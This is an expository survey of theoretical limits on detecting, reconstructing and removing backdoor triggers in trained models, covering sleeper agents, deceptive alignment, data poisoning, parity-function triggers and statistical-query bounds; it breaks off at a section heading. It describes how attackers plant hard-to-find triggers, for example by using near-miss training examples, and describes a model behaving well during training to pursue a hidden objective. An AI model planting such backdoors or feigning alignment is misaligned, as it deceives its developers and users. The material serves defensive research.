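# Computational hardness limits on detecting and removing hidden triggers in trained models

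## Hidden triggers, sleeper agents and kinds of hardness

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour together with the condition that activates it. That condition, called the trigger, is a property of the input, such as a particular phrase. Most research on backdoors is experimental. One group publishes an attack, another publishes a detector that catches it, and a third publishes an attack that evades the detector. In a smaller body of theoretical work since 2022, researchers have used cryptography and learning theory to try to establish what any defender with limited computing time could achieve.

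Take a coding assistant that writes sound code for almost every request, but inserts a security hole when the request meets a secret condition. A language model of this kind is a sleeper agent. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define it as a model that switches between two policies, a policy being a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs y for each input x:

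p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains the trigger, and p_base(y | x) otherwise.

They trained coding models of this sort with an eight-token trigger, following 2024 experiments by Hubinger and colleagues in which the hidden behaviour persisted through safety training.

A trigger can be a fixed phrase, a sentence structure, a writing style or a statistical pattern spread over many words. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) therefore treats the trigger as a rule that assigns 1 to every triggering input and 0 to every other input. A defender can block the phrase if only one satisfies the rule, but if endlessly many inputs satisfy it, the attacker can make a new one for each that the defender blocks. Some backdoors also have a backdoor key, a secret that lets its holder turn ordinary inputs into triggering ones. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning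 Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a loan classifier whose dishonest maker sells applicants a way to guarantee approval by slightly changing their details, perhaps the last digits of the requested amount.

### Conditional behaviour without an attacker

A model can also acquire a conditional policy when nobody plants one. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) describes a hypothetical case, deceptive alignment, in which training produces a system with an objective different from the one its developers train for. Deceptive alignment requires that the system's objective extend across parameter updates, that the system have some model of the objective it is being selected for, and that it expect the threat of modification to end at some point. Under these conditions, behaving well during training serves the system's own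 objective.

The paper's toy example is a robot on a three-by-three grid. Its developers train it to reach corner A, but its learned objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It runs five times, and the developers update it only after the first two runs. If it heads for B on the first run, the update redirects it to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs and to B afterwards, it reaches B three times. For the coding assistant, the trigger would be any evidence that training is over.

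Researchers have observed milder cases. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard test questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, which resembles the insecure training data, and the misaligned answers were on subjects unrelated to code. The coding format worked as a trigger, although nobody had chosen it as one.

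Most of the theory concerns planted backdoors. Its hardness proofs rely on an attacker who chooses the trigger rule or tampers with the model, and usually on a key that the attacker keeps. Ordinary training involves neither an attacker nor a key, so the proofs apply to deceptive alignment only by analogy.

### Installation channels and access

A planted trigger enters a model through its training data, through the randomness used in training, or through direct changes to the weights.

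The data channel requires the least from an attacker, who may only need to publish text that a developer later collects. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that poisoning 0.1% of a pretraining corpus made a command-line agent run a malicious command whenever the trigger appeared, and that the behaviour survived all later training stages. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, the trigger still fired on 1.4% of prompts in a single run. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) finds that larger models do not require proportionally more poisoned samples.

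Tampering with randomness is subtler. Many training procedures begin by drawing random numbers, and a dishonest trainer can draw them from a doctored source while following every other step correctly on the prescribed data. Changing the weights gives the attacker the most freedom, since the attacker can write a mechanism directly into the network. *Plato's Form* (2026) cites BadEdit, a method that edits the weights of a finished language model to tie a trigger to a chosen behaviour. Kaneko adds finer cases, including training inputs that the attacker has optimised against a secret key and a model that consults an outside service when it runs.

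A defender with black-box access can only send inputs and observe outputs, while one with white-box access can also read the architecture and every weight. Undetectability is always defined relative to one of these types of access. It means that no efficient test with that access can distinguish the backdoored model from one that a stated honest procedure would have produced. A backdoor can easily be undetectable to someone who queries the coding assistant but obvious to someone who inspects the model file.

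### Five tasks for a defender

"Defending against a backdoor" covers at least five different jobs.

| Task | For the coding assistant |
|---|---|
| Decide whether the model is backdoored | Judge a downloaded model with no particular request in hand |
| Find a trigger | Produce one request that brings out the insecure code |
| Reconstruct the trigger rule | Predict for any request whether it will bring out the insecure code |
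| Flag a triggering input at run time | Judge one incoming request before acting on the answer |
| Remove the behaviour | Obtain a model, or at least answers, free of the hidden policy |

In practice, solving one of these tasks often helps with the others. A working trigger is good evidence that a model is backdoored, and *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) notes that an estimated trigger can guide both repair and run-time flagging. The tasks are still separate problems in theory, and a proof that one is hard or easy does not, without further argument, establish how hard the others are.

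Deciding whether a model has a backdoor can be much easier than finding an input that triggers it. The clearest example is a backdoor that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues build from digital signatures, which only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check. A defender who reads the weights may well notice the part of the network that checks signatures and conclude that the model is backdoored, but still cannot feasibly produce an input that triggers the backdoor.

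Finding a trigger is also different from reconstructing the rule that produces triggers. In another of the paper's constructions, the attacker activates the backdoor by adding the same secret vector to any input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can recover the vector by subtraction and use the backdoor at will. Examples don't help in this way with the signature backdoor, because each signature is valid only for its own message.

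Removal can succeed where detection is impossible. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare it to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Their methods query the suspect model on random inputs related to the one of interest and combine the answers. The guarantee holds only if the correct answers follow a sufficiently simple pattern, such as a nearly linear function, and there is no reason to think that secure code does. *Plato's Form* points out that detection also has a limitation, since correctly flagging a model does not repair it.

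Flagging is different because the defender has a specific input, which may be the one the attacker wanted to use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied run-time flagging in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* because undetectable backdoors rule out a general method for judging a model without an input. Kaneko's theorem, which favours the defender, covers only reconstruction, and only defenders who already have representative examples of both triggering and ordinary inputs. Defenders often have only a small set of clean examples, which contains no clue to the trigger.

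### Statistical and computational hardness

A task is statistically hard when the defender's evidence is not enough to determine the answer, even with unlimited computing power. It is computationally hard when the evidence is enough but no feasible algorithm is believed to extract the answer.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) constructs a model that exhibits both. Its first layer is a random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m, and the trainer manipulates the sampling of this matrix in order to know a secret vector. Anyone who knows the vector can add it to any input to get a quite different input that produces almost the same output.

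Deciding whether someone doctored the matrix is statistically hard. The distributions of honest and doctored models differ by at most about √(m/n) in total variation distance, ignoring logarithmic factors. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. When m is much smaller than n, even a test with unlimited time and access to every weight does barely better than random guessing. Finding a vector that works as well as the secret one is only computationally hard, since an exhaustive search would find one. Honest models also contain such vectors, by chance, so finding one would not prove that the trainer doctored the matrix.

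A computation is "feasible" here if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size n. At n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, far beyond any computer. A probability is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below every inverse power of n, such as 1/n² or 1/n³. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if, for every polynomial-time test, the probability of flagging a backdoored model differs from the probability of flagging an honest one by a negligible amount. These definitions describe growth and do not by themselves determine how large n must be before a real attack or defence becomes impractical.

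Nobody knows how to prove such hardness outright, so researchers use reductions. They show that an algorithm for the defender's task would also solve another problem that they assume is hard. In the signature backdoor, for example, the backdoored model differs from the original only on inputs that carry a valid signature. Suppose a fast test could tell the two models apart by queries alone. It would have to submit an input with a valid signature at some point, because the models answer all other inputs identically. A forger who knows only the public checking key could then break the signature scheme by building the backdoored model, running the test on it and finding the valid signature among the queries.

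Secure signature schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most cryptographers believe one-way functions exist, but no one has proved it. Therefore, if they do exist, polynomial-time defenders with black-box access cannot detect this backdoor. Dropping any of those qualifications makes the statement false or unproved.

### Rare triggers and triggers without partial signal

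A trigger can be hard to deal with because it almost never occurs, or because its individual parts reveal nothing about the whole. These properties are separate, as a small calculation shows. Suppose each request to the coding assistant has 100 yes-or-no features (it mentions a date, it includes a comment, and so on), each present in half of all requests independently of the others. The attacker secretly picks 30 of them.

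Suppose first that the assistant writes insecure code only when all 30 secret features are present, which happens in about one in a billion requests. A tester who sends a million random requests has roughly a one in a thousand chance of seeing the behaviour. Near misses don't help, because a request with 29 of the features still gets sound code. But ten triggering requests, perhaps recovered after an incident, would nearly reveal the rule. All 30 secret features are present in all ten, whereas any given irrelevant feature has a one in 1,024 chance of being present in all ten.

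Suppose the assistant instead writes insecure code whenever an odd number of the 30 secret features is present. This rule is a parity function, and it fires on half of all requests, so the tester sees insecure code within minutes. The rule itself is hard to work out, because each secret feature is present in exactly half of the triggering requests and half of the rest, and every combination of up to 29 of them is also equally common in both groups. The order of a trigger is the smallest number of features that must be considered together before they correlate with it. The order here is 30, against 1 for the all-present rule, and there are about 3 × 10²⁵ ways to choose 30 features from 100. Gradient-based training improves a model by following partial correlations, and there are none here among fewer than 30 features. This obstacle is specific to such methods. A defender who suspects a parity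 and has enough exact examples can recover it by solving linear equations.

Kaneko tested a rule related to the parity rule on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The trigger depended on a secret weighted sum, modulo 1,024, of all sixteen numbers in the input, and it fired on half of all inputs. After fine-tuning on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models distinguished new triggers from non-triggers with 50 to 51% accuracy, which is chance, although they had memorised much of their training data. A defender trained on as many labelled examples did no better. When the trigger depended on just one secret position, the attacker's models reached 86 to 94% and the defender 85 to 93%. Both rules were secret and their triggers were equally common, so neither secrecy nor rarity explains the difference.

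A trigger can be rare among inputs and still easy for an attacker to produce. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues describe a checksum that splits the input into n groups of coordinates and fires only if the parity of the signs in each group matches that group's secret bit. Any given input has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of matching, but the attacker can make it match by flipping at most one sign per group. Finding the trigger by black-box testing is infeasible for large n, but a defender who reads the network can find the checksum and copy it.

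Backdoors that attackers install by ordinary fine-tuning tend to respond much more readily to inexact versions of their triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues fed fragments of a five-token trigger to models they had backdoored, and the fragments often set off the hidden behaviour. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token, the vertical bar at the edge of the trigger, worked about half the time.

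## Why gradient training struggles with parity functions

Unlike a fragment of a trigger phrase, a partly correct guess at a parity function's secret set is useless, as a short calculation shows.

### Uncorrelated candidates

Write each of n input bits as +1 or −1, and let S be a secret set of k positions. The k-sparse parity on S is the product of the bits at those positions:

χ_S(x) = ∏ x_i, taken over all i in S.

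"Sparse" means that k is much smaller than n. The product is −1 when an odd number of the secret bits are −1. For the coding assistant, let −1 at position i mean that the request has feature i, and suppose the assistant writes insecure code whenever χ_S(x) = −1.

The correlation of two parity functions is the average of their product over random inputs. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree half the time. In the product of the parities on two different sets, every position in both sets contributes x_i² = 1 and drops out. This leaves the parity on the positions in only one of the sets, and there is at least one such position because the sets differ. If the bits are uniform and independent, this remaining parity is +1 as often as −1, so the correlation is 0.

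Suppose the assistant's behaviour depends on the parity of k = 10 secret features out of n = 100. A defender who gets only nine of them right predicts that behaviour on 50% of requests, the same as a defender who gets none right. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) points out that the accuracy of a guess therefore gives no feedback on which features are right unless all of them are.

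Correlations with parities are also called Fourier coefficients. Any function f on n bits is a weighted sum of parities, where the weight of each parity is its correlation with f, and the squares of these weights add up to the average of f². If f stays between −1 and 1, the squares add up to at most 1, so at most 1/t² parities can have a correlation with f of size t or more. For example, no such function has a correlation of size 0.1 or more with over 100 parities, for any n. Most of the hardness results for parities use this limit.

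### Counting statistical queries

A statistical query (SQ) learner asks for averages over the data and gets approximate answers, without seeing individual examples. Michael Kearns introduced the model in 1998 as a way to design algorithms that tolerate noise, and *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) surveys the work that followed. Each query consists of a function q(x, y) of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and a tolerance t. The answer may be any number within t of the true average of q. For example, a learner might ask how often the assistant writes insecure code when a request has both feature 3 and feature 17.

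The lower bound follows from the limit on correlations. Because the label y is +1 or −1, any query splits into a part that doesn't depend on the label and a part of the form b(x)·y, with b between −1 and 1. The learner knows how the inputs are distributed, so it can compute the average of the first part without a query. The average of the second part is the correlation of b with the secret parity. The parities of at most 1/t² candidate sets have a correlation of size t or more with b. For every other candidate, 0 is a permissible answer, so an answer of 0 rules out at most 1/t² candidates. With N candidates, the learner may need about N·t² queries before only one is left.

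N is the SQ dimension of the class, which is the largest number d such that the class contains d functions whose pairwise correlations are at most 1/d in absolute value. For such nearly uncorrelated functions, Reyzin gives the bound as (dt² − 1)/2 queries. The class of all parities on n bits has SQ dimension 2ⁿ, and for k-sparse parities the dimension is the number of ways to choose k positions from n.

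There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose 10 features from 100. At a tolerance of 0.001, a query rules out at most a million of them, so the learner needs at least about 1.7 × 10⁷ queries. Answering each query means estimating an average to within 0.001, which takes roughly a million examples. A finer tolerance reduces the number of queries but increases the number of examples each one needs in the same proportion. Ke Yang proved in 2005 that if each query is answered with the actual average over fresh examples, the total number of examples must grow in proportion to the SQ dimension, whatever the tolerance.

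Identifying the secret among 1.7 × 10¹³ candidates takes about 44 bits, and each label supplies at most one, so a learner needs at least 44 examples. With 64 examples, a given wrong candidate matches every label with probability 2⁻⁶⁴, so the chance that at least one wrong candidate does so is about one in a million. A learner with unlimited computing power could therefore stop at 64 examples.

A parity on 10 features out of 100 is also small enough to find by exhaustive search. A computer that checks a billion candidates per second would get through all of them in under five hours. For a parity on 30 features out of 100, the same search would take more than 900 million years.

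### What the gradient contains

Gradient training computes how a model's error would change if each weight changed slightly, and then moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error. Let p(x) be the model's output and ∇p(x) the list of its derivatives with respect to the weights. For the squared error, ½(p(x) − y)², the expected gradient is

E[p(x)·∇p(x)] − E[y·∇p(x)].

The first term is the same for every secret set. The second is a list of correlations between the secret parity and the model's derivatives, so computing an expected gradient is equivalent to making one statistical query per weight.

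*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) bounds how much the gradient depends on the secret. When the weights are fixed and the secret varies over N uncorrelated candidates, the average squared distance between the gradient and its mean is at most G²/N, where G² bounds the average squared length of ∇p. With 1.7 × 10¹³ candidates, the part of the gradient that depends on the secret is typically no larger than G divided by four million. The bound holds for every differentiable architecture, so a deeper or wider network helps only to the extent that it increases G.

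Computers can represent numbers that small, but training only estimates the expected gradient from a batch of B examples, with a sampling error of roughly G/√B. For typical weights, the signal stands out from this error only when B approaches N.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on the parity of a random subset of d bits. The layer was wide enough to represent any such parity exactly. Once d reached about 30, accuracy stayed at chance for as long as they ran the training. Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, found a similar failure with pictures of 13 × 13 grids in which each square was black with probability one half. The label was the parity of the number of black squares. Their network learned its 1,000 training images but did no better than random guessing on new ones, much like the language models in Kaneko's experiment.

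Gradient training can struggle with parity even when there is no trap for it to get stuck in. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies the parity of all n bits in a tensor network, a model built from small linked arrays of numbers. The paper proves that no spurious local minimum of minimum norm blocks learning. A downhill path leads out of even a half-learned state, but the paper also proves that any such path is of order at least n/2, which can make further progress very slow.

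Gradients are almost as uninformative for some functions other than parities. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite a 2016 theorem by Shamir that covers labels given by a periodic function of a secret weighted sum of smoothly distributed inputs. Kaneko's weighted sum modulo 1,024 has a similar form, as does continuous LWE, a variant of learning with errors used to hide backdoors in a model's weights.

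### Where the argument is a theorem

Real training is not exactly SQ learning. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each update uses a gradient averaged over a small batch of b examples and rounded to some precision ρ. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, worked out when the difference matters, for models and training runs of polynomial size:

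| Batch size | What SGD can learn |
|---|---|
| Much larger than log n/ρ² | Nothing beyond what an SQ learner can |
| Smaller than 1/(8ρ) | Anything that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples, given a suitable network |
| In between | Not settled by these results |

If gradients are accurate to about one part in a thousand (ρ = 2⁻¹⁰), the upper threshold is a million examples times a logarithmic factor and the lower one is 128 examples. The SQ bound therefore provably applies to SGD with large batches and coarse arithmetic, but is only a heuristic for small batches. The researchers constructed the networks that escape the bound specifically to do so. We can reasonably expect that an ordinary network with random initial weights does not behave like them, but the theorem does not rule out the possibility that it does.

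Another weak point is that an SQ lower bound allows worst-case errors in the answers, whereas rounding and sampling errors in real training are not adversarial. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, note that an earlier hardness theorem for gradient methods holds only for certain adversarial errors. Their own theorem extends the result from expected gradients to gradients computed on a finite training set, but it also assumes unfavourably chosen errors.

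Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, replaced the adversary with random noise. For gradient descent with batches of m examples and noise of standard deviation σ, they showed that the error rate on a random parity is at least about

½ − (J/σ)·(1/m + 1/N)^¼.

J is the sum of the sizes of the updates the network would make if its labels were random. The result holds for every architecture and starting point, but it is weak at moderate sizes. For N = 1.7 × 10¹³ and unlimited batches, the last factor is about 0.0005, so the bound is informative only when J is less than about 1,000 times the noise. With batches of a million, J must be less than about 16 times the noise.

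SQ bounds also do not identify which parity is hard. They imply that every algorithm fails on some parity, which may depend on the algorithm. In practice, training fails even on the parity of all the bits, which involves no secret. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved hardness for each individual parity. They studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero until their weighted input becomes positive, trained by gradient descent with random Gaussian noise. Unless the number of steps or some other parameter is exponential in the size of the secret set, the trained network's correlation with the parity stays exponentially small.

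In the proof, the on-off pattern of a single unit with random weights has an average squared correlation below 6·e^(−k/4) with a parity on k bits, so the noise outweighs the gradient and the weights change at random. However, the theorem's constants are so large that, with 1,000 hidden units and noise of unit variance, it applies only to parities on more than 1,100 bits. For triggers on 10 or 30 features, the evidence that ordinary training fails is experimental.

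### What training can achieve on small parities

When k is small enough, gradient training does find the secret. Barak and colleagues tested this in 2022 on parities of 2, 3 or 4 bits out of 10, 20 or 30. They used 15 main network configurations, several loss functions and initialisations, and batches of 1 to 1,024 fresh examples. For every combination, at least one learning rate led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a multiple of k, close to the SQ limit. The largest of these problems, 4 bits out of 30, has only 27,405 candidate secrets.

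The network does not seem to have succeeded by random guessing, even though its training curves were flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. In a million repetitions, no run succeeded unusually early, whereas some random searches would have. The time to success depended mainly on the initial weights and hardly at all on which examples the network saw.

Barak and colleagues found that the gradient differs slightly between the secret positions and the rest. A unit whose weights are all 1 switches on when most of the bits are +1, so it computes the majority function. The gradient for its weight on a secret position is the correlation of majority with a parity on k − 1 bits. For any other position, the parity has k + 1 bits, and majority correlates less with it. The difference is of order n^(−(k−1)/2), so about n^(k−1) examples are enough to detect it, and repeated updates amplify it.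 Almost none of this progress appears in the loss, but it can be seen in how far individual weights have moved from their starting values.

These results are consistent with Shoshani and Shamir's because majority has unusually large correlations with big parities, while a unit with random Gaussian weights typically has exponentially small ones. Barak and colleagues' proof for standard two-layer networks therefore assumes initial weights of +1 and −1. Their experiments also succeeded with Gaussian weights, but only for parities of up to four bits, and training time grew more steeply at larger n.

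Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, closed the remaining gap between gradient training and the SQ lower bound. They used a version of sign SGD that keeps only the sign of each gradient component and ignores components below a threshold. A two-layer network with about 2ᵏ units, up to a constant factor in the exponent, learns a k-sparse parity from roughly n^(k−1) examples, compared with n^(k+1) in Barak and colleagues' proof. At about one query per example for each input bit and unit, training uses about nᵏ queries for fixed k, the same order as the lower bound. The network raises each unit's input to the k-th power, so its designer must know k in advance. For a parity of 10 bits out of 100, n^(k−1) is 10¹⁸ examples, before constants and logarithmic factors.

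*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) describes a trade-off between data and network size. Once the secret set is known, a network with a number of units proportional to k can compute the parity. But an idealised learner that cannot move its weights until a signal exceeds the noise can discover the set only if the number of examples multiplied by the network's effective width reaches about n^(k−1). Effective width counts only units that do different things. Wider networks can therefore learn from fewer examples, but width gives no other advantage.

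Recent experiments with sparse parities have been small. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) uses parities of 3 bits out of 40 to train a simple network and a transformer, the architecture behind language models. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) goes up to 4 bits out of 50, for which there are 230,300 candidate parities. Kim and Suzuki trained one-layer transformers on much larger parities, of 8, 16 and 32 bits out of 64. With 100,000 examples and only the final answers to learn from, the models settled almost immediately on an output near zero for every input, and using several layers did not help.

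### Solving equations instead of following gradients

The obstacles above apply to learners that work with averages. A learner that keeps individual examples can solve for a parity directly. Write a feature as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent, and let s_i be 1 if feature i is in the secret set. Each example then gives a linear equation,

s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + sₙxₙ = y (mod 2),

where y is 1 if the assistant wrote insecure code. Slightly more than n random examples almost always determine every s_i, and Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method of adding equations to remove unknowns, finds them in about n³ steps. For 100 features that is a million steps, and it makes no difference whether the secret set has 10 members or 30.

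Elimination requires correct labels, because a wrong label spoils every equation it is added to. At moderate sizes, a defender can work around some noise by repeating the elimination on different random sets of examples and checking each solution against further examples. A set of 100 examples is free of errors about once in 38,000 tries if 10% of labels are wrong, and about once in 3 × 10¹² tries if 25% are wrong. At any fixed noise rate, the number of tries needed grows exponentially with n.

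Better algorithms exist for learning noisy parities, but none is known to be efficient. The one in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, takes 2^O(n/log n) steps. It gave the first known example of a class that is learnable from noisy examples but not by statistical queries, so the SQ bound does not limit every algorithm, even under noise. For sparse parities, *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) reports that no known algorithm runs in time n^o(k), where the exponent grows more slowly than k. Researchers conjecture that none exists, even with unlimited examples. Barak and colleagues note that several cryptographic schemes rely on this conjecture.

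Abbe and Sandon observed in 2018 that exponentially small errors in the gradient are enough for their proof that gradient descent fails, but errors that small in the labels would not affect Gaussian elimination.

SGD can also carry out elimination, given suitable initial weights. Abbe and Sandon (2020) construct a network whose initial weights encode a general-purpose learning algorithm. When SGD trains it on one example at a time, the updates store examples and run the algorithm, and the network ends up computing the secret parity. The initial weights do not depend on the secret, and the construction tolerates moderate noise. It stops working with large batches because averaging destroys the information about individual examples. Abbe and Sandon concede that there may be no practical reason to run an algorithm this way. An attacker who can choose such weights could also write the trigger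 into the model directly.

### Biased inputs and curricula

Parities are exactly uncorrelated only if the bits are uniform and independent, and features of real requests seldom are. Suppose the features are independent but each is present in only 10% of requests, so each bit has an average of 0.8. For a parity on k bits, the covariance between the label and a secret bit is then 0.8^(k−1) × 0.36, where 0.36 is the variance of the bit, and the covariance with any other bit is zero. With k = 10, the covariance for a secret bit is about 0.05, and 10,000 examples are enough to measure it with an error of about 0.006. A defender could therefore find all ten secret features by testing each feature separately.

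With 30 secret features, the covariance falls to about 0.0006, and the same method needs tens of millions of examples. But if each feature is present in only 1% of requests, 10,000 examples are enough again. When an odd number of secret features is present, that number is then nearly always one, so the parity behaves like a rule that fires when any secret feature is present. A trigger based on the parity of rare words would therefore be far easier to learn than the worst case. To get the full hardness, an attacker needs features that are each present about half the time and nearly independent.

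Neural networks can exploit biases in the input distribution. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (2020) analyses gradient descent on a mixture of two input distributions, one of which makes the secret positions visible. Kou and colleagues cite a 2023 result that training on a mix of sparse and dense inputs in a planned order, called a curriculum, reduces the number of examples needed to roughly n. The biased inputs reveal which positions matter, and the network can then learn from the other inputs how to combine them.

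### Supervised intermediate steps

A parity on many bits becomes easy to learn if the training data include partial results. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave networks sets of k small pictures, each with a line sloping up or down, and asked for the parity of the slopes. With only the final parity as a label, training slowed as k increased, until the networks made no progress in 20,000 steps. Networks that also received the slope of each line as a label did far better after 2,500 steps.

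Kim and Suzuki applied the same idea to transformers that write out intermediate steps, as language models do in a chain of thought. They arranged the k secret bits in a tree, in which each step multiplies two earlier values. With 64 input bits, each step in the first layer only requires finding the correct pair among 2,016, and that pair correlates perfectly with its label. If the model sees the correct earlier steps during training, a method called teacher forcing, a single gradient update suffices in theory, given somewhat more than n² examples. A model trained this way learned the parity in an experiment with 32 secret bits out of 64. A model that built on its own intermediate steps improved on some of them but never on the final answer, unless a filter held back later steps until the earlier ones were informative.

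Reinforcement learning depends on partial results in the same way. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proves that a one-layer transformer can learn the whole chain in one update if it receives a reward for each correct step. If only the final answer earns a reward, the update contains very little information about the secret set.

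*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) tested a pretrained language model, Llama 3.2 1B, on a related task. The model received 16 bits and had to produce a chain of 16 linked steps, each ending in a parity of three bits. A random answer had a 1 in 65,536 chance of being valid. After supervised fine-tuning on 1,024 examples, ordinary reinforcement learning never earned more than the small reward for correct formatting. The model learned the task in under 700 iterations when training began with most of a correct solution filled in and gradually revealed less of it.

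In the sparse-parity experiments, only someone who knows the secret set can supply the partial results as labels. An attacker can do this, which affects how easily parity-like triggers can be planted in language models. A defender who has only a log of requests and outcomes lacks these labels.

### Flipping one bit at a time

A defender who can query the model on chosen inputs can find the secret set directly. The defender picks any input x, records whether the hidden behaviour appears, then flips one bit of x and queries again. The parity changes sign if that bit is in the secret set and stays the same otherwise. Repeating this for each of the n bits reveals the whole set in n + 1 queries. For the coding assistant with 100 features, that is 101 requests, whether the secret set has 10 members or 30. The SQ learner needed at least 17 million queries for the 10-member set because it could only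 query averages over random requests and could not compare two requests that differ in one chosen feature.

Amani and colleagues use a similar effect to explain why their method works. When the model explores the last step of a nearly complete solution, it generates two valid endings that differ in one bit and the resulting parity. Everything earlier stays fixed, which exposes the dependence between the two.

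Noise affects this method much less than it affects elimination. Suppose the assistant's behaviour departs from the rule on a random 10% of inputs. A comparison between two inputs that differ in one bit is then right 82% of the time. Repeating the comparison from 51 random starting points for each feature and taking the majority result identifies the whole set with more than 99% probability, and takes about 10,000 queries.

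The hardness of parities therefore limits passive learners, who must work with whatever examples they have, but not an auditor who can choose the inputs. The auditor does need a list of candidate features that includes the secret ones, and a way to change each without disturbing the others, which is harder with the style of a paragraph than with a row of bits. The auditor must also be able to recognise the hidden behaviour, which can be difficult because insecure code, for example, can look like an ordinary mistake. Finally, changing one secret bit must visibly change what the model does. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues' checksum fires only when many separate parities all match their secret values, so from almost any starting point, flipping one bit changes nothing the auditor can see.

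## Which triggers can be planted through training data

An attacker who poisons training data knows the trigger rule, but the model still has to learn it from examples through gradient training. Gradient training has difficulty learning parity functions, so triggers based on them are also difficult to plant this way. Most simpler triggers avoid this difficulty, including many that almost never occur in ordinary use.

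### Conjunctions and parities

Most published triggers for language models are words, phrases or small sets of words that must appear together. A trigger that requires k tokens (words or pieces of words) to be present at once is a conjunction. The coding assistant that writes insecure code only when all 30 secret features are present has a trigger of this kind.

That trigger almost never fires on ordinary requests, so the covariance between any one secret feature and the insecure code is 2⁻³¹, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. An attacker can raise the covariance to 1/8, nearly 270 million times as large, by writing training data in which half of the examples are triggers and the rest are random requests. Each secret feature is then present in all of the triggers and about half of the other examples, however large k is.

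A model trained on such data might learn to respond to only some of the features. The attacker can discourage this with near misses, which are examples that contain all but one of the k secret features and keep their normal answers. Near misses also weaken the correlation between each secret feature and the altered answer. If each near miss lacks a feature chosen at random, a given secret feature is present in (k − 1)/k of them, so its frequency differs between triggers and near misses by only 1/k. For 30 features, that is about 3 percentage points, which a few thousand examples can reveal.

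A parity trigger has no signal of this kind to amplify. Below its full order, every combination of secret features is equally common among triggers and non-triggers, so changing the share of triggers in the training data makes no difference. With k = 10, the frequencies are:

| Training data | Secret feature present in triggers | Secret feature present in other examples |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction, with random requests as the other examples | 100% | about 50% |
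| Conjunction, with near misses as the other examples | 100% | 90% |
| Parity | 50% | 50% |

So a trigger can be extremely rare in use and still be easy to install, as long as its order is low.

Trained models often respond to parts of a conjunction, as expected if they learn it token by token. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) used the trigger "tell me seriously" in a model that classifies short film reviews. The whole phrase produced the attacker's label 99% of the time and "seriously" alone 21%, though some of the latter cases may be ordinary classification errors. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), the trigger was "James Bond". Each name alone had some effect, but less than the pair, and reversing their order made the trigger much weaker.

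Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of near misses in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, using a trigger made of two ordinary words, one in the instruction and one in the text to classify. They fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on data in which 3% of the examples contained the trigger. When each type of near miss was half as common as the trigger examples, the model also fired on 35% of inputs that contained only the instruction word. With equal numbers, the rate fell to 3.4%. The model also fired when both words were in the same part of the prompt, until the researchers added near misses for that case.

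A trigger of k tokens has 2ᵏ − 2 incomplete combinations, or 1,022 for ten tokens. An attacker may not need to train on all of them, because a model that adds up evidence from each token and learns to reject inputs with nine of the ten will normally reject inputs with fewer.

*Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) describes a training objective that makes the backdoor respond only to a combination of tokens. This is meant to make the trigger harder to find by searching the finished model. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, for example, a defender would have to try 900 million ordered pairs. But someone with labelled examples can avoid this search, because each trigger token is still more common in inputs that activate the backdoor than in near misses that don't.

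### Installing a trigger rule means learning it

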